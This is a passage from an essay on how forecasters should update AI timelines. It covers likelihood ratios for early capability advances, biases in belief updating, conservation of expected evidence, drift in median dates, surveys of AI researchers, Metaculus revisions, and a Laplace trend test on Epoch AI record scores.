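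| Chance that a later result repeats the first | After one early advance | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 20% | 25% | 39% | 54% |
| 50% | 25% | 31% | 37% |
| 80% | 25% | 27% | 29% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the chance of repetition is 50%, three early advances provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent ones. Even a 20% chance removes a good deal of the evidence. If two advances share a cause entirely and the third is unrelated, the answer is 50%.

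No one can look up the chance of repetition, but a forecaster can gauge it by asking whether the first early advance would still make her expect the second if she knew for certain that her model had the pace right. The more strongly it would, the less the second advance should add to the evidence from the first.

Two advances from the same laboratory usually have a common cause, since the models may share training data, methods and sometimes most of a training run. Advances from two laboratories are more independent, but laboratories often adopt the same method at about the same time. If every company has just increased its spending on reinforcement learning, early results from three of them may still have one main cause.

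Results on the same type of task can also be linked. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt argues that easy checking helps AI in two ways. Companies can train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, and a model can write its own tests as it works and improve its solution until it passes them. This would explain a whole group of impressive software projects. A forecaster who has seen ten of them has strong evidence about AI's ability on checkable software tasks, but perhaps only as much evidence about AI in general as one or two surprises would provide. Greenblatt thinks judgment depends mostly on other parts of training, so an early advance in judgment would add more.

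Results on a single benchmark share the benchmark's faults. If its few long tasks happen to suit current models, every new model will look more capable than it is.

News about a single model is the easiest to misjudge because it arrives over many months. A commenter in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* describes how this might happen. A company publishes benchmark results, and a couple of weeks later the public can try the model. Over the following weeks developers find better ways to use it, and over the following months researchers test it for safety. A year later, someone releases a similar model that anyone can download. The commenter argues that there is something to learn at each stage. But a forecaster who had already inferred from the benchmarks that the model was very good should not be surprised again when it turns out to be useful.

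She can deal with much of the dependence by revising her forecast after every surprise. If the first early advance raises her forecast for the next model and that model only meets it, she learns little, but if the model beats it, she has a second surprise that the shared cause explains less easily. Greenblatt had a second surprise of this sort with Opus 4.6. If he had kept comparing new models with a forecast from a year earlier, a single jump in capability could have made every later model look like a new surprise.

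A shared cause makes the run weaker evidence, but the advances are still real. The training method might go on producing early advances for years, and progress would then be faster than the forecaster's model predicts. Counting the advances can't show whether that will happen, so once she knows they have one cause, she will learn more by asking how long the method can keep producing them.

### How much variation to expect

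The likelihood ratio of 3 came from assuming that early advances are fairly rare when the forecaster's model is right. If AI models vary a lot from one to the next, early advances will be common even when the forecaster is right, so they will be weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Rouder and Morey, in *Teaching Bayes' Theorem*, describe the strength of evidence as relative predictive accuracy. A hypothesis gains support only to the extent that it predicted the result better than the alternatives did.

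We can see the effect by measuring each new model in months ahead of schedule. Suppose that if the forecaster is right about the pace, models land on schedule on average, and if progress is faster, they land three months ahead on average. Individual models scatter around the average in a bell curve, equally wide in both cases. The likelihood ratio for a model that lands x months ahead is then

exp((3x − 4.5) / s²)

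where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely models scatter. If s is two months, a model that lands three months ahead has a likelihood ratio of about 3, as in the main example. If s is four months, the same result has a ratio of only about 1.3. Three independent surprises of this size would then take the forecaster from 10% to about 21%, instead of 75%.

Some of the scatter is measurement error. If true capability varies by two months and the benchmark adds an independent error of three and a half months, the total scatter is about four months. METR's time horizons can easily be this noisy, since its interval for Opus 4.6 spans between three and four doublings.

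By the same formula, an advance can be early and still count against faster progress. When s is two months, an AI model that arrives one month ahead of schedule has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7, because one month is closer to what the forecaster expected than to the three months predicted by the rival hypothesis. Advances only a little ahead of schedule are mild evidence for a small speed-up and against a large one, a distinction that is lost if the forecaster records only that they were early.

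Ideally, she should decide how much scatter to expect before the results come in, based on how far earlier models landed above or below the trend. If she decides afterwards, she can make almost any result look like either a shock or ordinary variation.

### Counting an acceleration twice

Some forecasts already include an acceleration. Suppose a forecaster expected time horizons to double every six months through 2025 and every four months in 2026. Horizons then grow eightfold in 2026, whereas the old doubling time would have given a fourfold increase. Progress has sped up as she predicted. If she now triples her odds that progress is faster than her model says, she counts the acceleration twice, once when she built the forecast and again when it came true. A result that matches her forecast should lower those odds. With the numbers in the main example, her probability falls from 10% to about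 5%.

She may still be right to shorten her timeline. Before 2026 she presumably gave some weight to the possibility that the acceleration would come late or never, and she can now drop those scenarios. That justifies an update, but a smaller one than if her model had also been wrong about the pace.

Feedback from AI to AI research can also lead to double counting. Greenblatt points out that when AI turns out to be more useful than expected, it is closer to later milestones and is also speeding up the research that leads to them. A forecast should include both effects. But in many models of AI progress, research already gets faster as AI becomes more capable. If a forecaster enters the higher capability in such a model and also raises the rate of progress by hand, she counts the speed-up twice.

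Other people's forecasts raise the same problem. If ten forecasters shorten their timelines after seeing the same two models, someone who has already taken those models into account learns much less from the ten forecasts than she would from ten independent studies. She still learns something if the forecasters noticed evidence she missed or are better at interpreting the evidence they share.

### How people learn from short runs

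Few people work out likelihood ratios when they read about a new model. Psychologists and economists have spent decades testing how well people revise their beliefs without calculating them, mostly with coins, cards and balls, where the experimenters know the right answer.

In 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described "belief in the law of small numbers," the tendency to expect a small sample to closely resemble the whole population. As Tversky (1990) recounts in *Decision Under Conflict*, they studied how confident researchers were that an experiment's result would hold up when repeated. Even people trained in statistics drew sweeping conclusions from small samples. Someone who makes this mistake will treat three early advances as a reliable picture of the pace of AI progress and shorten their timeline too much.

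A related error is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance corrects itself, so that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, describes a German survey that asked for the chance of heads after a sequence ending in three heads. Of those surveyed, 60% correctly answered 50%, 21% gave a lower figure and 9% a higher one. A forecaster who thinks this way will underestimate how often chance produces a run, so she might conclude too quickly that a run of early advances can't be luck and move her date too close. But if she is already sure that the pace hasn't changed, she might expect a disappointing model next because she thinks one is due, and leave her date too late.

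Dale Griffin and Tversky tried to explain why people sometimes learn too much from evidence and sometimes too little. They distinguished the *strength* of evidence, such as the proportion of heads in a sample, from its *weight*, such as the size of the sample. They told 16 Stanford students that a spun coin would land on one side three times out of five, but not which side. The students saw samples of 3 to 33 spins and estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads.

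For such a coin, only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters. Three heads out of three and ten out of seventeen both make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads. The students' median answers were 85% for the three spins and 59.5% for the seventeen. After 19 heads in 33 spins, the right answer was 88%, but the median was only 60%. Across all the samples, strength affected the answers nearly six times as much as weight, though the two should have had equal effects. The study had only sixteen students, but a later experiment with 500 people also found that people react less to several signals than to one signal of the same total strength.

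If forecasters behave like the students, they will react too much to three early advances out of three and too little to ten out of seventeen. The first error makes a timeline too short and the second makes it too long. The second is probably harder to notice, because a record of slightly more early than late arrivals attracts little attention.

Griffin and Tversky also tested what people do with a low starting probability. In another group of 40 students, they told some that a coin had a 10% chance of favouring heads. After seven heads in ten spins, the right answer was 36%, but the median answer was 60%. Even after five heads in ten, which is no evidence either way, the median was 22.5%. A forecaster who neglects her starting probability in this way will become too confident that progress is faster, and will move her predicted date too close.

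Benjamin's review of the wider literature points the other way. To his surprise, people overwhelmingly infer too little from evidence, even from small samples. They also underweight their starting probabilities, which can partly hide this underreaction, and they tend to update less when the evidence goes against what they already believe. A forecaster who gives faster progress only a 10% chance would then make too little of early advances and keep her timeline too long, while one who already expects rapid progress would make too little of late advances and keep it too short.

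Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, explain much of this disagreement. They noticed that earlier experiments with a single signal had always used a fairly strong one. So they showed 500 people a card from one of two decks with different mixtures of suits and asked which deck it came from. They made some of the mixtures almost identical, so that the card was only weak evidence. People treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong ones as only about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

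Their explanation is that people usually know which way evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they assume it is moderately strong. News about AI seems to fit this well. Almost everyone can see that an early advance points to a nearer date, but hardly anyone knows how much nearer.

The early advances in the main example, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, are strong enough that people would tend to underreact to them. The curve that Augenblick and his colleagues fitted to their data implies that people would treat such an advance as if its ratio were about 2.6. Three independent advances would then raise a probability of 10% to about 65% instead of 75%, leaving people's timelines slightly too long. The error is larger for small items of news, which people overreact to. Twenty independent items with a ratio of 1.05 each should raise a probability of 10% to about 23%, but the curve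 implies that people would reach about 40%. A forecaster who follows AI news every day therefore risks a timeline that is too short, even if no single item changes her estimate much.

Whether people overreact to news also depends on how far off the outcome is. When Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to predict who would win a game, the fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence about the result, and underreacted to those in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock options also moved too much when the outcome was far off, and in the options market this changed only in the last two weeks or so. AI milestones that may be many years away are more like the first quarter. The economists suggest that even a string of good news can be fairly weak evidence about the long run, although they did not test this directly.

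Experimental participants are not professional forecasters, and those who had practised the task or scored well on a test of careful reasoning made smaller errors, so AI experts may do better. But *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts more overreaction when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, which describes AI forecasting fairly well.

What a forecaster is asked to estimate may affect her update as much as the evidence does. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information and asked them either to infer a hidden state or to forecast a future outcome. People underreacted when they inferred the state and overreacted when they revised their forecasts. If this carries over to AI, a forecaster who asks whether progress is faster than she had assumed will tend to update too little,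 and one who directly estimates the date of AGI will tend to revise it too much. A forecaster could reduce both errors by writing down a likelihood ratio for each surprise, using it to update her belief about the pace of progress, and only then working out the date.

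## Whether forecasts may keep moving in one direction

A forecaster who follows AI for several years may notice that most of her *revisions*, the changes between her successive forecasts of the same event, have gone in the same direction. Suppose she moved her date for AGI closer in each of the past two years and expects to do so again next year. If she already knows how next year's evidence will change her forecast, it seems odd to wait rather than make the change now.

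The rule behind this argument is *conservation of expected evidence*. A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its chance. The forecaster in the earlier example is 10% sure that progress is faster than her model predicts. She gives an advance a 60% chance of arriving early if progress is faster and a 20% chance if it isn't. Before she sees the next advance, she should therefore give it a 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%, or 24%, chance of being early. An early advance would raise her probability of faster progress to 25%, and any other result would lower it to about 5.3%. The weighted average is 0.24 × 25% + 0.76 × 5.3%, or 10%, the same as her current probability.

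The same holds for any claim H and any evidence E:

P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

The left side is the average of her possible future probabilities for H, and the right side is her current probability for H. If the two differ, she has contradicted herself.

The rule requires the average expected revision to be zero, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. The forecaster in the example is 76% sure that her next revision will be downward. She is right not to lower her forecast now, because the possible rise is about three times as large as the likely fall.

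### The case for moving now

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to AI in a 2023 essay, "Predictable updating about AI risk". He had noticed that people became much more worried each time a better model came out, even if they would have predicted the improvement. He argued that if the model didn't surprise them, they probably should have been that worried already. He was writing about the probability of a catastrophe, but his reasoning applies to any event, including the arrival of a milestone by a given year.

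One of his examples was his own record. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the kind of AI that could cause one at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that if such a system were built, he would be about 92% confident that things would turn out fine. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He thinks people hold many predictions only in the abstract until they see the thing they predicted.

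An AI timeline can contain the same mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by 2030. She is also 80% sure that a model will complete a month-long software project on its own next year, and says that seeing this would raise her 20% estimate to 40%. Since 80% of 40% is 32%, her estimate should already be at least 32%, even if a failure would lower it to zero. One of her three numbers has to change, although the rule doesn't determine which.

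Carlsmith also infers from the rule that a forecaster should never give more than a 1 in x chance that her probability will grow to x times its present size. If she is at 20% and thinks she will more likely than not reach 40%, her average future probability is above 20%, which breaks the rule. A forecaster at 5% should give at most a 1 in 8 chance of ever reaching 40%, whether in one jump or in thirty small revisions.

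This shows which past revisions look suspicious. When Greenblatt went from 15% to a bit below 30% in the spring of 2026, he could coherently have thought beforehand that such an increase was almost 50% likely. Going from 1% to 30% would look more suspicious, because a coherent forecaster should have given that at most a 1 in 30 chance.

Carlsmith's argument depends on the forecaster trusting her future reaction. In his example, someone who is afraid of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now. This exception matters for AI timelines because the experiments on sports fans and option prices suggest that people overreact to news about distant outcomes. A forecaster who expects the next impressive model to shorten her timeline may be predicting her own overreaction, in which case she should react less when the model arrives.

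Carlsmith also doesn't want people to keep an old number just to be consistent. If a forecaster has moved much further than her old forecast allowed, the old forecast may just have been bad. He thinks she should say so and go straight to the number she now believes.

### When steady revision is coherent

Some people sum up the argument by saying that anyone who sees a trend in her own beliefs should "just update all the way" to its end. The blog post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* objects that a steady trend can be rational. Its example is someone who believes that AI will cause a catastrophe unless a researcher finds a way to prevent it. Her probability of catastrophe rises slightly each month without a solution but would fall sharply if one were found, so the many small rises are balanced by the small chance of a large fall.

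The same pattern can occur in a timeline forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will automate AI research by 2035 unless progress stalls in the next five years, and she gives a stall a 10% chance each year. Her initial probability of automation by 2035 is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. With each year that passes without a stall, it rises, first to 66%, then to 73%, 81%, 90% and finally 100%. She therefore has a 59% chance of revising upward five times in a row. If she noticed the trend after two years and jumped to 100%, she would be ignoring the remaining 27% chance of a stall.

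The example also suggests that a forecaster who has only ever moved her forecast earlier should be able to name the events that would have moved it later, and say how likely she thought they were. If she can't, the defence may not apply to her. Outsiders will find this hard to check because people rarely publish the full reasoning behind their beliefs, as *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* points out.

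The post acknowledges that the slogan is sometimes right. If a forecaster's long timeline rests on one obstacle and AI overcomes it, she should make the whole update at once instead of looking for a new obstacle.

A commenter under the post suggests that when a steady trend has no explanation like the stall, the forecaster has probably made a mistake, but she may be updating too much rather than too slowly. The commenter worries that she has counted the same evidence several times, for instance by updating whenever another person announces a new belief. In that case, she should undo some of her updates, and extrapolating them would take her further from the truth.

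Coherent forecasters can also produce a one-way record because evidence tends to push people towards the truth. If the claim in the main example is true, the next advance has a 60% chance of taking the forecaster from 10% to 25% and a 40% chance of taking her to 5.3%, so on average she will rise to about 17%. If the claim is false, she will fall to about 9% on average. She can predict the direction only in hindsight, because she doesn't know beforehand whether the claim is true. If AGI arrives in 2030, people who started with a median of 2050 will probably have moved earlier many times, and that alone won't show that they were slow to update.

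Evidence can temporarily move a forecast away from the truth. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is on a river that has an 80% chance of ending in a waterfall. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the crew, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign that says so. They will probably see no sign, which will raise their risk to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AGI will probably come late can expect their forecast to move earlier for a while, as long as the moves are small.

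### Why dates drift later by default

The examples so far have been about the probability of a fixed event, such as automation by 2035. Most forecasters report a median date instead, and conservation of expected evidence doesn't apply to medians.

The simplest timeline has a constant hazard, which means that the chance of the milestone arriving in the next year stays the same however long people have already waited. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, compounded continuously. The median wait is 6.9 years. If a year passes without the milestone, the median wait is still 6.9 years, so the median date moves a year later, and this repeats every year until the milestone arrives. The forecaster can predict each revision without having made a mistake.

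The probability of a fixed event follows the rule. At the start, the milestone has a 63% chance of arriving within ten years. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, nine years remain and the chance falls to 59%. But there was a 9.5% chance that it would arrive in that first year, which would have raised the probability to 100%. The weighted average is 0.905 × 59.3% + 0.095 × 100%, or 63%.

A median can also jump without much news. Suppose a forecaster gives 46% to AGI in 2032 and 54% to AGI in 2060, so her median is 2060. She thinks there is a 10% chance that next year's research will rule out the early date. If it doesn't, her probability for 2032 rises only to 51%, but her median moves 28 years earlier, to 2032. She was already 90% sure that her median would move this way. The mean date does follow the rule that a forecaster should not expect her forecast to move in a particular direction,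 but forecasters seldom report the mean, because a small chance of a very late arrival can make it much later.

How fast a median drifts depends on the shape of the timeline. If almost all of a forecaster's probability lies between 2040 and 2045, she learns next to nothing when 2027 passes without AGI, and her median barely moves. The median drifts much more if the timeline is broad and has substantial near-term probability. Kokotajlo, for example, put the chance of arrival by 2028 at 27%. If 2028 ends without the milestone and he learns nothing else, his new median will be the date that used to be his 63rd or 64th percentile.

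Anyone still forecasting AGI has seen only years in which it didn't arrive, so forecasts move later by default. A forecaster whose median moves earlier year after year is moving against this drift. With a constant hazard, the median date moves one year later for each year without AGI, so even a forecaster whose median stays at 2032 for three years must have seen enough encouraging progress to offset a three-year shift.

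### Testing a record of revisions

Economists have long worried that forecasters revise too slowly, and they have developed tests that require only the forecasts, or the forecasts and the outcomes. In 1987, William Nordhaus proposed one that compares successive revisions of a forecast of the same event. If a forecaster uses all her information, this quarter's revision should be unrelated to last quarter's, because her forecast should already reflect anything last quarter's news implied. Nordhaus found that economic forecasters often revised in the same direction several times in a row, which suggests that they incorporated news too gradually.

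His test can be run before the outcome is known, but it needs many revisions. By a standard calculation, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive revisions needs about 30 pairs. A forecaster who revises every quarter would take more than seven years to produce that many. For a correlation of 0.3, the researcher needs about 85 pairs, or 21 years of revisions. Medians are unsuitable for the test because their natural drift would look like slow revision. Even probabilities for a fixed year can mislead if the only event in the sample hasn't happened yet, since small downward revisions are then normal.

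Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) compared forecast revisions with the errors that followed. Suppose a forecaster raises her prediction for a benchmark score from 60% to 70%, and the result is 75%. Her ten-point revision was five points too small. If this happens regularly, she should revise about one and a half times as far. If results regularly fall short of her raised forecasts instead, she has been overreacting.

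This test requires known outcomes, so it can't yet be applied to forecasts of AGI dates. It could be applied to forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue or time horizons, with at least two forecasts of each result. The sample sizes are similar to those for Nordhaus's test, but the unit is now an independent resolved question.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test to the average forecast of professional economists and found that it moved too little. That doesn't show that any of them was irrational, because if they get the news at different times, each can react fully while the average moves slowly in the same direction for months. The same could easily happen on a forecasting website or in a survey of researchers.

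Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) measure the total movement of a belief by squaring each change in a probability p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A question that starts at 50% has an uncertainty of 0.25, which falls to zero once the answer is known, so the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average. Five swings between 30% and 70% would already add up to 0.8. A forecaster whose probabilities often move this much is reacting too strongly to news that turns out not to matter.

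Steady revision can also fail this test. If a forecaster climbs from 10% to 50% in eight equal steps, her movement is only 0.02, but her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.25. This counts as excess movement, because evidence should on average make people more certain. Eight equal steps from 50% to 90% would count as too little movement. The first result suggests that she began too confident that the event wouldn't happen, and the second that she was slow to accept that it would.

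One record proves little here too, because movement equals the fall in uncertainty only on average. If beliefs start at 50% and change in small steps, a researcher needs about 20 resolved questions to detect movement that is 1.5 times as large as it should be, and about 85 if it is 1.25 times as large. For unresolved questions, the researcher can compare movement with the fall in uncertainty so far. Adding forecasters helps less than it seems to, because they are all watching the same AI systems.

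No public record of AGI forecasts comes close to these sizes. The revision histories can still show whether forecasters have kept moving in one direction and whether extrapolating those revisions would have worked well.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest history of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. The table shows its results beside two medians from the forecasting website Metaculus.

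| Forecast | When made | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| | Summer 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| | October 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | January 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| | January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| | July 2026 | October 2032 | 6.2 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2025 | April 2027 | 1.7 |
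| | July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 |

The researchers' date has moved earlier in every survey. The latest results were already more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, implies 2060, because it describes 2047 as 13 years earlier than the previous result. The two figures may come from different ways of processing the answers. Each respondent gives a few dates and probabilities, and researchers have to use their judgment to fit a curve to each response and to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*.

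Three moves in the same direction are not many, since all three would agree a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. The moves were also very uneven. The forecast date hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in fourteen months and another five years earlier in the next fourteen. The 13-year change made up about two-thirds of the total and looks more like a reaction to a large surprise than slow, steady revision. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys that recorded it.

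Between 2016 and 2022, the median forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved about a year earlier. On a constant-hazard timeline, which assumes the same chance of arrival each year until it happens, six years without high-level machine intelligence would have moved the median six years later. The 2022 respondents therefore probably took the progress they had seen as some evidence that it would arrive sooner. The size of the shift we can infer from this depends on the shape of their timelines.

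AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reused almost all of the questions from 2016, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) did so again. The respondents changed much more. According to AI Impacts, the 2022 survey covered two conferences and had 738 participants, while the 2023 survey covered six venues and had 2,778. The biggest drop in the series therefore coincides with the biggest change in who was answering, and the published medians don't show how much of the drop, if any, came from that change.

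The latest survey went to 19,874 addresses, and about one in ten people replied. After AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 were left. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts samples from. If these researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the latest survey's date is too late, and the true shift may be larger than the table shows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions that people who work in AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve, which would make the dates too early. This would affect every survey, but it would change the trend only if the optimism had grown or shrunk.

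In 2019, Zhang and colleagues recontacted respondents from a 2016 survey, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes as the first time anyone had done so for forecasts of AI progress. The 296 respondents in 2019 expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. However, the 2019 survey changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so its date for that milestone isn't comparable with those from the other surveys.

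Answers to these surveys depend heavily on wording. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task, though the two questions sound similar. That gap is about three times the whole shift in the date for tasks since 2016, so most respondents probably don't have a worked-out timeline that they revise in the way the rule describes. Still, the date for occupations has also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023 and then to 2098, which makes it less likely that the trend comes from a quirk of one question.

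### Forecasters who moved both ways

The Metaculus medians have moved in both directions. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the median date for the first general AI system moved 28 months later during 2025. By July 2026 it had moved 13 months earlier. Someone who fully updated on the trend in January 2026 would have pushed the date even later, just before the trend reversed.

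The median for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone, moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026. Eleven of those months could be ordinary drift, because that much time passed without the milestone being reached. The other five are harder to explain, because in the first half of 2026 many forecasters were coming to expect faster progress. The question requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including an old video game, and forecasters may have decided that nobody was in a hurry to run them. People also join and leave Metaculus questions, which can move the median even if nobody changes their mind.

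Following a single forecaster avoids the problem of changing respondents. By his own recollection, Kokotajlo arrived at a median of about 2030 when he put his own numbers into Cotra's Biological Anchors model. He later moved it to 2027, and then to 2028 in early 2025, after the models Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came out. In April 2025 he said he would shorten his timeline if that summer's results showed time horizons already growing faster than exponentially. By the time of the forecast that Ord quotes, his median was back at 2030, though for a somewhat more precisely defined milestone. He moved it earlier again in April 2026, when the AI Futures Project recalculated its dates with a faster trend in time horizons.

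Some of these moves had little to do with news about AI. Wiblin says that *AI 2027*'s first model didn't account for improvements becoming harder to find as AI gets better. Including this factor pushed the forecast dates back by one to two years. The rule assumes that a forecaster has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows, and nobody has. Such a correction is evidence about how reliable the model is, but not that progress is slower or faster.

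Wiblin reversed his view the quickest. In late January 2026 he explained why people in the industry had moved their forecasts later. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had become much better at mathematics and coding, but the skill hadn't spread to messier work as many had hoped. An employee of an AI company told him this had lengthened their timeline because it removed one plausible path to very rapid gains. Wiblin also thought more than two-thirds of the improvement had come from giving models longer to think, and that companies couldn't afford another such increase. Reinforcement learning also looked extremely inefficient. All this pointed to slower progress in 2026.

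Wiblin said at the time that he would be pretty shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. By 3 July, he could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He also took back part of the argument about thinking time. A Redwood Research analysis had found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of the cost of a person, even as the tasks got longer.

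The change of direction doesn't break the rule, because coherent forecasters often reverse themselves. Wiblin had also said in January that he wasn't very confident in the case for a slowdown, because companies had always found something new to scale up when an old method ran out. He didn't give probabilities, so we can't measure how far his forecast moved in total. But across the industry, forecast dates moved earlier at the start of 2025, later in the second half of the year and earlier again in 2026. If probabilities swung as much as the mood did, forecasters over these two years were more likely overreacting to each piece of news than revising too slowly.

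Both of Greenblatt's revisions in 2026 shortened his timeline, the first in the spring and the second after METR's November report. Two revisions are far too few to test for a trend. To extrapolate from the spring revision, he would have needed to know in April what METR would find in November.

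## Testing whether advances are arriving closer together

AI companies now announce a new best model every few weeks. After its release in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 kept the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for 100 days, though OpenAI's o1 came close with 98. The median leader between February 2024 and June 2026 lasted about seven weeks. These shorter leads could mean that progress has sped up, but dates can also seem to bunch together when the underlying rate is constant, so we need to know how much bunching to expect from chance.

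### Random events bunch

Suppose advances arrive at random, independently of each other, at a constant average rate of one every two months. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of exactly k advances in a period that contains λ on average is

λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

For a two-month window, λ is 1. The chance of no advance is 37%, of one 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. Of the 18 such windows in three years, we should expect about seven to have no advances and one or two to have at least three. Someone living through one of the busy windows would see at least three times the average number of advances, and could easily think the pace had picked up.

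About 63% of the gaps between random events are shorter than average, because a few very long gaps pull the average up. Gaps can also shrink several times in a row by luck. Three successive gaps can fall in six orders by length, all equally likely, so one time in six each gap will be shorter than the one before.

Chance matters much less when there are many events, because a random count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. If there are six advances a year on average, a year with four or eight would be unremarkable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. This was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before the release of Claude Mythos, so the old record was at most about 430. Chance would typically move a count of that size by only about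 20, which is far too little to explain the increase. But the disclosures weren't 1,500 separate advances in AI, since many of them probably came from people using the same model.

### The Laplace test

The Laplace trend test is a simple way to check whether events are becoming more frequent. Engineers use it to find out whether a machine is breaking down more often, or a program less often. They take n events in a period of length T, measure the time of each from the start of the period, and calculate

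z = (mean event time − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

If the rate is constant, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. Its expected time is T/2 and its standard deviation is T/√12, so the mean of n event times has a standard deviation of T/√(12n). The test statistic, z, is the number of these standard deviations by which the mean event time is later than T/2. A positive z means the events are concentrated towards the end of the period and are arriving closer together, and a negative z means they are arriving further apart. With a constant rate, z exceeds 1.64 about 5% of the time and 2 about 2% of the time.

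For example, suppose a year has four advances, at the ends of months 5, 8, 10 and 11. The mean time is 8.5 months, T/2 is 6 months, and T/√48 is about 1.7 months, so z is only about 1.4, even though each wait is shorter than the one before. Random timing would produce a z at least this high about 8% of the time.

In *Optimal properties of the Laplace trend test for soft-reliability models*, Gaudoin (1992) proved that the test is optimal for several standard models of how software becomes more reliable. It works best for telling a constant rate from one that changes exponentially, according to *Trend Tests for Repairable Systems Analysis*, the manual for one statistical program. A low z means only that there isn't enough evidence to reject a constant rate, according to Minitab's *What is a trend test?*, so it doesn't prove that the rate is constant.

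### Record scores since GPT-4

This table lists every day from GPT-4's release to June 2026 on which the best score in Epoch AI's table rose. When several models beat the old record on the same day, only the best one appears. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models after GPT-4, but its table has 16 such days.

| Date | Best model | Days since GPT-4 | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 1.0 |
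| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 392 | 0.7 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 426 | 1.2 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 464 | 1.2 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 548 | 6.6 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 644 | 6.2 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 742 | 2.2 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 764 | 2.2 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 819 | 0.9 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 877 | 2.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 938 | 0.5 |
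| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 980 | 3.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1,003 | 1.3 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 1,059 | 1.1 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 1,087 | 2.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1,136 | 3.4 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, bring the total to 18 events. The test period runs from GPT-4 to the next record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The total excludes GPT-4 and Astra because their dates define the period and so couldn't have fallen anywhere else in it.

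Epoch AI has not published a Laplace test of these records, so the results below are new calculations from the dates. The period from GPT-4 to Astra is 1,269 days, and its midpoint is day 634.5. The mean event time is day 815.6, about 181 days after the midpoint. If the rate were constant, the mean event time would have a standard deviation of 1,269/√216, or 86.3 days, so z is about 2.1. A z this high would occur about 2% of the time at a constant rate.

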